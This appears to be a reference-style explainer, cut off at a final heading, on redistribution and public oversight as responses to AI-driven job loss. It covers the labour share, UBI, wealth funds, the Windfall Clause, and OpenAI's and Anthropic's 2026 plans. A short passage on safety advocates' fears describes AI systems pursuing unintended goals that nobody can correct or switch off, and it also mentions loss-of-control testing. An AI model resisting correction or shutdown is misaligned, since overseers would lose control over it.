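# Redistribution and public oversight as responses to economic change from AI, and their links to AI safety advocacy

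## What redistribution and public oversight of AI mean

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), redistribution means using taxes, payments or shared ownership to spread the income from AI beyond the people who own it. Public oversight means public power over how companies build and use AI. Governments have long done both in other industries, from taxing oil to licensing medicines. For AI, the two have been linked because a few companies build the most capable systems and some economists expect those systems to take over much of the work people now do for wages. Income would then move from workers to the owners of AI companies, chips and robots.

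The extreme case is transformative AI, which Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that production no longer needs human work. No such AI exists yet, but they consider it a plausible future that governments should prepare for. Many current proposals make sense only if something close to it arrives.

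### Labour share, capital share and who owns what

Economists divide a country's income into two parts. The labour share is the part that people earn by working, including benefits such as employers' pension contributions. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of assets as profits, dividends, interest and rent.

The US labour share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put it at 52.8% for businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported the fall in a broader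 Commerce Department measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. The global labour share has fallen less. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that it had dropped 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, a loss to workers of $2.4 trillion a year, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*.

The measured labour share depends partly on how much of business owners' income is counted as pay, since many owners also work in their own firms. The Bureau assumes that they earn the same hourly rate as employees in their sector. Tax law also gives some owners a reason to take their earnings as profit. The blogger econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, reports an estimate by the economists Zidar and Zwick that this relabelling accounts for about a third of the decline. A low labour share also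 does not prove that AI is reducing it. Liberty Street Economics found that the fall since the pandemic follows the pattern of earlier business cycles.

Whether a fall in labour's share of income increases inequality depends on who owns the assets. Imagine a country of ten people with a total income of 100. Work earns 60, split evenly among all ten, and assets earn 40, which goes to one owner. The owner receives 46 and the others 6 each. If machines take over most of the work, so that work earns only 20 of the 100, the owner receives 82 and the others 2 each. If all ten owned equal parts of the assets, each would receive 10 both before and after the change. In *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, Milanovic (2017) argues that in real economies, too, a rising capital share can pass almost directly into higher inequality under capitalism but need not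 do so at all under socialism.

The usual yardstick for inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. To calculate it, take the average gap between two people drawn at random and divide it by twice the average income:

Gini = (average gap between two people) ÷ (2 × average income)

In the imaginary country the Gini is 0.36 before the machines arrive and 0.72 afterwards. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, according to the economist Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He puts the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (He first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that has since gone offline.) For shares in public companies he estimates well over 0.9. No direct measurement exists, so he worked from the holdings of broad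 groups in 2023. The wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of the stock, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. Even if holdings were equal within each group, the Gini would be 0.9, and the very unequal holdings within the top 1% raise it further.

Growiec and colleagues explain why wealth is more concentrated than income. Skills and schooling vary, but each person has only one brain and can't leave it to an heir, while people can accumulate and inherit assets without limit. They argue that ownership of AI is even more concentrated, because training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can compete, and because a company can copy its software almost instantly onto any hardware it has.

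Recent gains have gone mostly to people who already held shares. The top 1% of US households held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, up from $23.9 trillion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's FRED series *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). They held 31.7% of the nation's total wealth, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Trammell notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that the poorest half hold about half their wealth in housing, which he expects to gain little from automation.

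### Four ways to share the income

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, sort the main proposals into four types. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots able to do most human jobs.)

| Form | What people receive | Who owns the income-earning assets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash, with no conditions | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Every adult gets the same sum each month, working or not |
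| Universal basic services | Free public services that cover all basic needs | Mostly private owners, whom the state taxes | Free food and housing on top of free schools and health care |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Assets of their own, often with limits on selling | Each citizen | Every child gets shares in an index fund and later lives partly on the dividends |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services out of the fund's returns | The state | Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend; Norway's helps pay for public services |

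Creating a public fund establishes who owns the assets, but how the public benefits from them is a separate choice. Alaska and Norway both built their funds on oil money. Alaska's dividend works much like a small basic income, while Norway's fund supports a welfare state that is closer to universal basic services, though Norway does not provide everyone with food and housing.

Trammell and Ho distinguish these proposals mainly by how much control they give people over the assets, as distinct from the income. Under a UBI, citizens can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund adds the powers of a shareholder, and it keeps collecting dividends if a company moves abroad. UBC gives those rights directly to citizens. The ranking is loose, because a democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively could give the public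 more say than millions of scattered small shareholders, and a UBC scheme with non-voting shares would give citizens very little.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons to spread ownership of assets directly instead of leaving people to buy them with their UBI. First, many people might save too little or invest badly, out of habits formed when wages could support them. Second, if concentrated ownership would let a few rich people dominate politics, wide ownership might protect everyone, including those who own nothing. Third, large funds can invest in private companies that small savers cannot. The third reason favours a state fund over individual accounts, so accepting the general case for spreading ownership still leaves a choice between the two.

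Each of the four needs a source of money or assets. Growiec and colleagues list taxes on capital, wealth, consumption, land, energy, robots, compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) and tokens (the units of text or data that an AI model processes). A government can also acquire shares directly, by purchase, gift or law.

### Regulation, shareholder votes and public provision

Public oversight of AI can take three forms. The most familiar is regulation, in which a legislature passes rules, an agency enforces them, and the company stays privately owned. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Regulation applies to every company within the country's jurisdiction, even those in which the state has no stake, but it is weaker when a company can move elsewhere.

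A government or public fund that owns voting shares in a company can help choose its directors and vote on the matters that company law puts to shareholders. It keeps those rights wherever the company operates. Its influence depends on the size of its holding and the class of its shares, since a company's founders can keep a majority of the votes while selling most of the stock.

Public provision means a public body builds or runs AI itself, as governments already run laboratories, broadcasters and water supplies. It might train its own models, or own a computing centre that universities and hospitals can use. Advocates call this public AI. It gives a government direct control over only the systems that public bodies run, which leaves out those of private companies.

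A country can adopt oversight and redistribution separately. It could tax AI companies heavily and distribute the money to its citizens without ever inspecting a model, or license every model without redistributing the profits. A sovereign wealth fund with voting shares provides some of both, which is why Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies has drawn interest from people who care mainly about inequality and from people who care mainly about safety.

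### What safety advocates fear

Safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for policies to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. They fear that developers will build systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can correct or switch off, and that companies and governments will give such systems so much control over the economy and the armed forces that people cannot take it back. They also fear misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. These dangers worry them more than low wages do, and a monthly payment would not prevent them. Economists who study redistribution mostly assume that the problem of controlling AI is solved. Growiec and colleagues, for example, draw their conclusions for a world in which transformative AI is "human-aligned", meaning that it acts as people want it to.

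Redistribution and AI safety may be linked because the same few companies could both hold the wealth from AI and build the most dangerous systems. If leading models stay as expensive to train as they are now, a public stake in those companies would capture much of the income from AI and give the public a vote at the companies making the riskiest decisions. It is less clear how a government would use that vote once its budget depended on the companies' profits.

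The other link is political power. Democracy and the welfare state spread after industrialisation. One explanation, which Trammell and Ho set out, is that employers and rulers needed many skilled workers, who lived close together, could read and could strike. If AI makes their labour unnecessary, people may lose the means to insist on anything, including safety rules that companies dislike. Some researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a wider process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Trammell and Ho think the argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose work has little or no market value. But workers and their families make up most of the electorate in those countries, so the payments are weak evidence about a country where hardly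 anyone's work is needed.

### From robot taxes to AI dividends

Proposals to tax automation are older than modern AI. US Senator Joseph O'Mahoney introduced a bill for such a tax in 1940. Interest revived in 2016, when Elon Musk said that governments would have to pay people whose jobs robots had taken. In 2017 Bill Gates called for a robot tax, the European Parliament rejected one, South Korea cut its tax breaks for investment in robots, and the economist Yanis Varoufakis proposed a "universal basic dividend". In the campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, Andrew Yang proposed a basic income and Bill de Blasio proposed a robot tax.

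By 2026 attention had moved towards ownership. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in favour of public wealth funds, and by July Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that lasting job losses would probably require long-term income support (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). In June Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). In August the British member of parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*). By September James Talarico was campaigning for a US Senate seat in Texas on an "AI dividend" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). In October Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund and Musk announced a gift of SpaceX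 shares to American children (Diamandis, 2026, *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*).

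## The case for relying on growth and existing institutions

Opponents of these plans, most of them libertarians and conservatives, argue that AI does not justify a special tax or a public stake in companies. They say that new technology creates work as well as removing it, that competition passes much of the gain to customers, and that ordinary taxes collect part of the remaining profit. They also argue that special taxes and seized shares would discourage the investment that produces the gains, that politicians would abuse the shares' voting rights, and that other countries would move ahead. Several think tanks and commentators made this case in June 2026, within weeks of Senator Sanders's call for the public to own half of the large AI companies.

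### New work and lower prices

When a machine makes something cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more workers. Suppose programmers can write software in half the time and its price halves. If customers then buy three times as much, programmers will work 50% more hours. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that software has followed this pattern since the 1950s, whereas farming lost most of its workers because people can eat only so much. They add that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Others, such as telegraph operator, died out because people stopped wanting the service. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives the example of radiologists,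 whose numbers have grown in the ten years since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would almost disappear within five.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that income has been shifting from labour to capital. His measure of the US labour share excludes taxes and depreciation, and it is near its long-run average of 69%. The record low in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures comes from a measure that includes depreciation.

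Customers also gain when companies compete on price. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, says in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that OpenAI and Anthropic are cutting prices to hold off each other and cheaper Chinese models. R Street uses this to argue that the companies have no profits to share, but the price cuts also mean that customers are getting some of the benefit. The libertarian magazine Reason argues more broadly, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI*, that AI already benefits most Americans, for example through earlier detection of breast cancer and through retirement accounts, whose average balance rose 11% in the year to early 2026. The retirement figure is weak evidence because it doesn't separate AI from everything else that moves share prices, and because the poorer half of US households own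 hardly any shares.

### What existing taxes collect

Governments can use ordinary taxes on whatever profit competition leaves. The federal government takes 21% of a company's profit, then up to 23.8% of the rest when the company pays it out or shareholders sell at a gain. On $100 of profit, that is up to $21 plus $18.80, or about 40%, and Michel points out that the top federal rate on wages is almost the same. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) make a similar argument in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, written for the Tax Foundation, which favours low rates on broad tax bases. They write that AI companies' share prices have risen faster than their taxable profits, but that investors will owe tax when they sell. Property tax revenue is already rising, and in 2025 revenue from data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower the tax burden on its residents.

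Critics reply that few owners of capital pay close to 40%. The economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the effective rate at about 25% on labour and only 5% on equipment and software. Michel answers that the gap is largely due to timing, because companies can deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips and saves $21 in tax on its other profits, so its owners have put in $79. If the chips bring in $110 a year later, the owners keep $86.90 after tax, a return of 10%, which is what they would have earned with no tax. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the income. It gains almost nothing from an ordinary investment, but it would still collect 21% of any exceptional profit. The measured rate on equipment can therefore be low even if an AI windfall would be taxed substantially.

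That answer works only for profits that companies report in the United States. Large technology companies routinely shift profits to low-tax countries, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits*. Shareholders can also postpone tax on their gains by not selling. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants the government to tax these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs, according to a Thomson Reuters report on the institute's brief. Rich countries also depend heavily on taxing work. Income taxes and social contributions bring in more than half of revenue in most of them and corporate taxes about 12%, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

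If a company replaces an employee paid $100,000 with AI that costs $60,000, the government loses $17,000 at the 17% average federal tax rate on labour that Michel cites. The company's profit rises by $40,000, which yields $8,400 in corporate tax and at most another $7,500 from shareholders, perhaps years later. Tax on the AI supplier and its staff might make up the difference, unless the supplier earns little or reports its profit elsewhere.

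Michel accepts that Congress could improve the taxation of exceptional profits, but he wants it to do so for every industry. He also argues against special AI taxes because companies would build their data centres abroad. This is a fair objection to taxing chips, but it doesn't address profits that have already left. A destination-based cash-flow tax, which William Gale, Adam Looney and Elena Patel proposed in a Brookings series, might satisfy both sides. It would let companies deduct investment immediately, as Michel wants, and would tax them according to where their customers are, so moving a headquarters would not lower their tax.

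### What special taxes and seized shares do to investment

A tax on compute raises the cost of AI before anyone has earned a profit from it. Businesses that use AI pass the cost on to other businesses, so some products are taxed several times over. Michel adds that the tax base is so small that even a 100% tax on $1.4 trillion of AI spending, an optimistic forecast for 2027, would not cover the federal deficit. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, which favours taxing capital more broadly, agrees with him that a compute tax would discourage the training that improves models. But it also notes that a tax on a true windfall leaves the underlying investment intact, so this objection to taxing compute doesn't automatically apply to taxing exceptional profits.

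Under the Sanders bill, AI companies would pay in shares, as Thomson Reuters reported, so they would lose no cash. Gross receipts only determine which companies are liable. R Street is therefore partly wrong to criticize the bill as a tax on gross receipts that would leave AI companies, which were still losing money, with nothing to reinvest.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, makes a better argument. A company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's stake. The rule would also apply whenever the company issued shares later. Suppose the company is worth $200, half owned by the Treasury, and sells new shares to raise $20 for a data centre. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $220 and the Treasury owns $110 of it, having paid nothing. The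 new investors hold $20, and the original private owners are left with $90, down from $100. Those owners would gain only if a project funded with new shares were worth more than twice its cost.

A one-time levy on existing wealth would not reduce the reward for new projects if investors were sure it would never be repeated. A permanent claim on new shares would reduce that reward, most of all for young companies that can't yet fund themselves from profits. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that this matters more for AI than for oil, the source of Norway's fund, because oil is already in the ground, while the value of AI depends on companies continuing to invent.

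The claim that less investment would let China win is shakier. R Street writes that the bill would give China the lead, but other opponents of public ownership don't think anyone can win such a race. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, also from Cato, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) write that the competition with China has no finish line. Narayanan rejects the idea that the first country to reach some level of AI ability will collect the economic rewards, because those depend on how well a country uses AI.

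### Votes in politicians' hands

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected on different grounds. He wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blamed for frightening the public with talk of mass job losses, but he worried about political power. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports Sacks's warning that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, watch citizens and make their benefits depend on approved behaviour. Hours later, Trump effectively endorsed the idea of a public stake, as Fortune (2026) reported, and his administration already held stakes in about 20 companies. Conservatives remain divided. Vice President Vance has suggested that the government buy some AI shares, while Allison Schrager of the Manhattan Institute opposes both his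 idea and Sanders's.

The think tanks describe less dramatic abuses. Under the Sanders bill, the public's directors would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare even against the company's financial interest, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The American Action Forum expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep out new competitors. It also fears that giving public directors the same instructions at every AI company would lead rivals to coordinate. R Street predicts that a president who had promised voters a dividend would press companies for quick profits before elections. It also expects investors to count on a bailout whatever the law says, because the government has repeatedly rescued other enterprises it sponsored after saying it did not guarantee their debts.

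Huddleston and DeHaven also warn of a conflict of interest, since a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of the government's own shares. They cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin's view that taking half a company's stock would probably violate the constitutional ban on seizing property without compensation. Their best evidence of political pressure is a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product. But the government did that without owning any shares, so preventing government ownership would not stop it from interfering in companies' decisions.

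Other countries' funds suggest that good design can limit political interference. Reason points to Russia, which is draining its national fund to pay for war, though it considers such a grave abuse unlikely in the United States. The Hoover Institution essay offers Canada's pension fund as a contrast, because an independent board makes its investment decisions and politicians can't easily change the rules. Even Norway's fund, which the essay calls widely admired, faces constant argument over which companies are ethical enough to own. The Canadian and Norwegian funds keep politicians away from individual companies, whereas the Sanders plan would give a public commission votes so that it could influence companies.

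The blogger Cameron (2026) adds in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the plan's two aims conflict. Technology companies pay tiny dividends, so a fund that promised citizens 5% a year would have to sell shares to make the payments, and it would lose the votes that came with those shares.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Relying on existing institutions is safer if change comes slowly. The best-known argument that it will is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as they have of other tools, without drastic policies, and that its largest effects on the economy will take decades. Those effects could still be large, since they count electricity as normal too.

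They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the slowest and brings most of the gains. Factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric generator gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power to any spot on the factory floor, and to rearrange buildings and jobs around that.

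Narayanan and Kapoor use software engineering as their test case because AI has spread quickly there and faces few regulations. They split the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deciding and delivering, which people still do, are now the bottlenecks.

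In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they withdrew their earlier view that AI only seemed to be arriving quickly because of a cognitive bias. New abilities now reach everyone at once, they wrote, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They also said that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. By July 2026 Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct "unless and until" some such break occurs. He still held that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work, because unreliable products, regulation and old ways of organising work would continue to slow adoption.

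*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the opposing view that sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, which would speed up the slow stages as well. Adoption data can't yet show which view is right, because modest effects on the whole economy are consistent with both slow adoption and the early part of fast adoption. Some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is also a political choice, since they want laws and norms that keep people accountable for what AI does. A government that shared R Street's fear of falling behind China might refuse to pass such laws.

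Their thesis is a reason to think there is time for ordinary policy, which could include a good deal of redistribution. They expect inequality to be among AI's harms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan told policymakers to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". The Carnegie Endowment classes the pair as "the patient", separate from "the excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen. Carnegie recommends trials of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one.

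### If production no longer needed people

The argument that new jobs will replace lost ones fails if transformative AI arrives, because machines would do the new jobs too. Radiologists and programmers have kept their jobs because AI has so far taken over only part of their work.

Goods would still get cheaper, but that helps only people with money to spend. If someone's income falls by 80% while prices halve, they can buy 60% less than before. Taxes on profits would still bring in revenue, perhaps far more than now, but existing benefits would not pass enough of it on. Bunn and Muresiano want to improve unemployment insurance instead of creating an AI fund. They point out that a US scheme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it is hard to prove what caused a layoff. That is a good reason not to require workers to prove that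 AI took their jobs. But unemployment insurance pays for a limited time, on the assumption that workers will find another job. If they couldn't, the government would have to support them indefinitely. It could do that from general taxes without owning any shares, so this outcome would defeat the case against large-scale redistribution but not necessarily the case against public ownership.

Taxes on capital would reduce investment even if no one had a job. A tax on chips would still mean fewer chips. Michel also claims that workers end up paying these taxes through lower wages, but that holds only if people still earn wages. Without wages, the cost would fall on owners and customers.

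People who lived on government payments would find it harder to oppose the government, so fears about political power would grow. These people would also have reason to fear a handful of private owners, a danger these critics discuss much less. Huddleston and DeHaven propose to address it by making it easy for new companies to enter the market, which would be difficult if training a leading model still cost more than almost anyone could raise.

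## The AI companies' plans for sharing gains in steps

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, both published plans in which they argued that governments should prepare now to share the gains from AI, and should share more as AI disrupts more work. Nobody can predict how severe the disruption will be, so a permanent basic income might be premature today, but waiting for proof could leave too little time to act. Academics had already developed a more precise version for companies to adopt on their own.

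### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a legal commitment to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The money would benefit people worldwide, especially those AI had harmed, for example by retraining people who had lost their jobs.

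The amount owed rises in brackets, as with an income tax, but the brackets are fractions of world output. The paper gives these provisional rates:

| Part of the company's yearly profit, measured against world output | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% on the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. The company always gains by earning more, because it keeps at least half of every extra dollar.

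Signing would cost little at first, because a company would probably never earn that much. For a company with a 1% chance of earning it, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in today's terms, some 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise lawful, since American courts judge a board's decision by what it could expect at the time. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

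O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. But the Clause requires only the companies' consent, not a political majority, and it could send money abroad, which most taxes do not. They worry that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying. No AI company appears to have signed such a clause. With world output above $100 trillion, a company that signed one would owe nothing on its first $100 billion of yearly profit.

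### OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

OpenAI released a 13-page paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper is about preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

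OpenAI's main proposal is a public wealth fund that AI companies would help start (The Next Web, 2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The Decoder points out that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and companies to work out. Until the source of the fund's assets is settled, nobody can say how much it would pay.

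OpenAI also wants to move taxes from payrolls to capital. To keep Social Security funded as machines do more of the work, it suggests higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI, and "taxes related to automated labor". Companies that keep and retrain their workers would receive incentives linked to wages.

Another proposal would let workers take some of the gains as free time. Employers and unions would run trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. For someone who now works 40 hours, that raises hourly pay by 25%, so the employer breaks even only if the worker produces 25% more per hour.

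OpenAI also proposes that unemployment benefits and wage insurance increase automatically when job losses from AI pass a preset level, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Congress could then set the rules before a crisis. But someone would have to decide which losses AI had caused, and similar decisions have been hard in the US program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade.

By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund. It had offered grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

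### Talks about donating shares to the government

OpenAI's own stock was one possible source of assets for the fund. The company proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares and had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. No legal mechanism for the plan existed, according to Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026).

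In July, the Financial Times reported more detail, summarised in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Each leading US AI company would put 5% of its shares into one government fund, which might pay dividends to residents as Alaska's fund does. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it. The talks were at an early stage and do not appear to have produced an agreement by early December 2026.

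Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 5% of its value annually would give each person about $6 a year. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $63. A stake of this size would support people only if AI companies came to earn a large part of the national income. Senator Sanders's bill would require a 50% stake.

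The timing also created a conflict of interest, a concern Abdullahi (2026) raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The White House had recently asked OpenAI to release its GPT 5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners, NBC Palm Springs reported. OpenAI was therefore offering a gift to a government that was deciding when OpenAI could sell its products.

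### Anthropic's three levels of disruption

Anthropic began with *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which collected nine proposals from other people and grouped them by how badly AI might affect workers. The company stressed that these were not necessarily its own positions. They included training subsidies, a sovereign wealth fund, a value-added tax and a low annual tax on the wealth of businesses. The company said that taxes on compute or tokens deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue. Another of the nine, faster permits for data centres and power lines, would help its business.

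In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States, with different measures for three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, help with finding jobs, simpler job licensing, and tax credits for companies that move staff to new roles instead of dismissing them |
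| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, and rules or incentives to slow job losses |
| Above any historical peak | Long-term income support, new taxes, new ways to share income or ownership, and more public spending on jobs such as teaching and care |

Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, according to Fortune (2026), so the first group of measures is meant for conditions close to today's. The investment accounts build on those the federal government already opens for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and to workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. The existing accounts can hold only index funds, but Anthropic wants them to hold shares in AI companies as well.

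The accounts would start early because they grow slowly. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,410 after eighteen. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

Wage insurance would help sooner, by temporarily topping up the pay of people forced into worse-paid jobs. Anthropic cites US evidence that such payments get more people back into work, and that savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax cover the cost. It adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

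At 10% unemployment the priority is to extend unemployment benefits. Anthropic points to research on the Great Recession and the pandemic, which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. The monthly payments would also go to people who had looked for a first job without success. Anyone who took a job in a field short of workers, such as health care or child care, could get more.

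Anthropic also says that at this level it would support regulation to slow the pace at which companies replace workers with AI, an unusual position for a company that sells AI. It insists that the rules apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

If unemployment rose above its historical peak, benefits would gradually stop depending on past wages. Someone who used to earn $120,000 and someone who used to earn $40,000 would end up with the same payment. That would be close to a basic income for people without jobs.

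To pay for it, Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, broad consumption taxes, and levies on AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue. To share the proceeds, it lists a UBI, a sovereign wealth fund, shares for workers in AI companies and much larger investment accounts. But it says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this level, and gives no tax rates or payment amounts. Gizmodo mocked the company for having only "a concept of a plan".

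### Basic income, safety rules and the money pledged

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework. He wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a UBI.

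Amodei argues that governments usually hesitate to redistribute because taxes slow growth, which is hard to achieve. He expects powerful AI to make growth fast and robust while concentrating its rewards, so sharing them would become the harder problem. He also thinks AI may replace human thinking too broadly and quickly for new kinds of work to appear in time, as they did after earlier technologies. Both predictions depend on AI becoming much more capable than people at most mental tasks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, the lower levels of the framework might be enough.

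Amodei presented a UBI as only a partial answer. He considers people's need for meaning and agency more important than income, and he sees policy mainly as a way to give society time to work out how to meet that need.

The company also released a safety proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Under it, approved outside testers would check any model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei compares the system to how the United States tests and certifies aircraft.

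Anthropic's page *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces both frameworks as "two sides of the same challenge", though a government could adopt either one alone.

Anthropic pledged $350 million alongside the frameworks. Of this, $200 million would go to a research fund for trials to find out which promising policies work, and $150 million would pay for a national early-career fellowship. At least 400 host organisations would each receive $10,000 and free use of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Fortune (2026). The fellowship would therefore also introduce Anthropic's product to hundreds of organisations.

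### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

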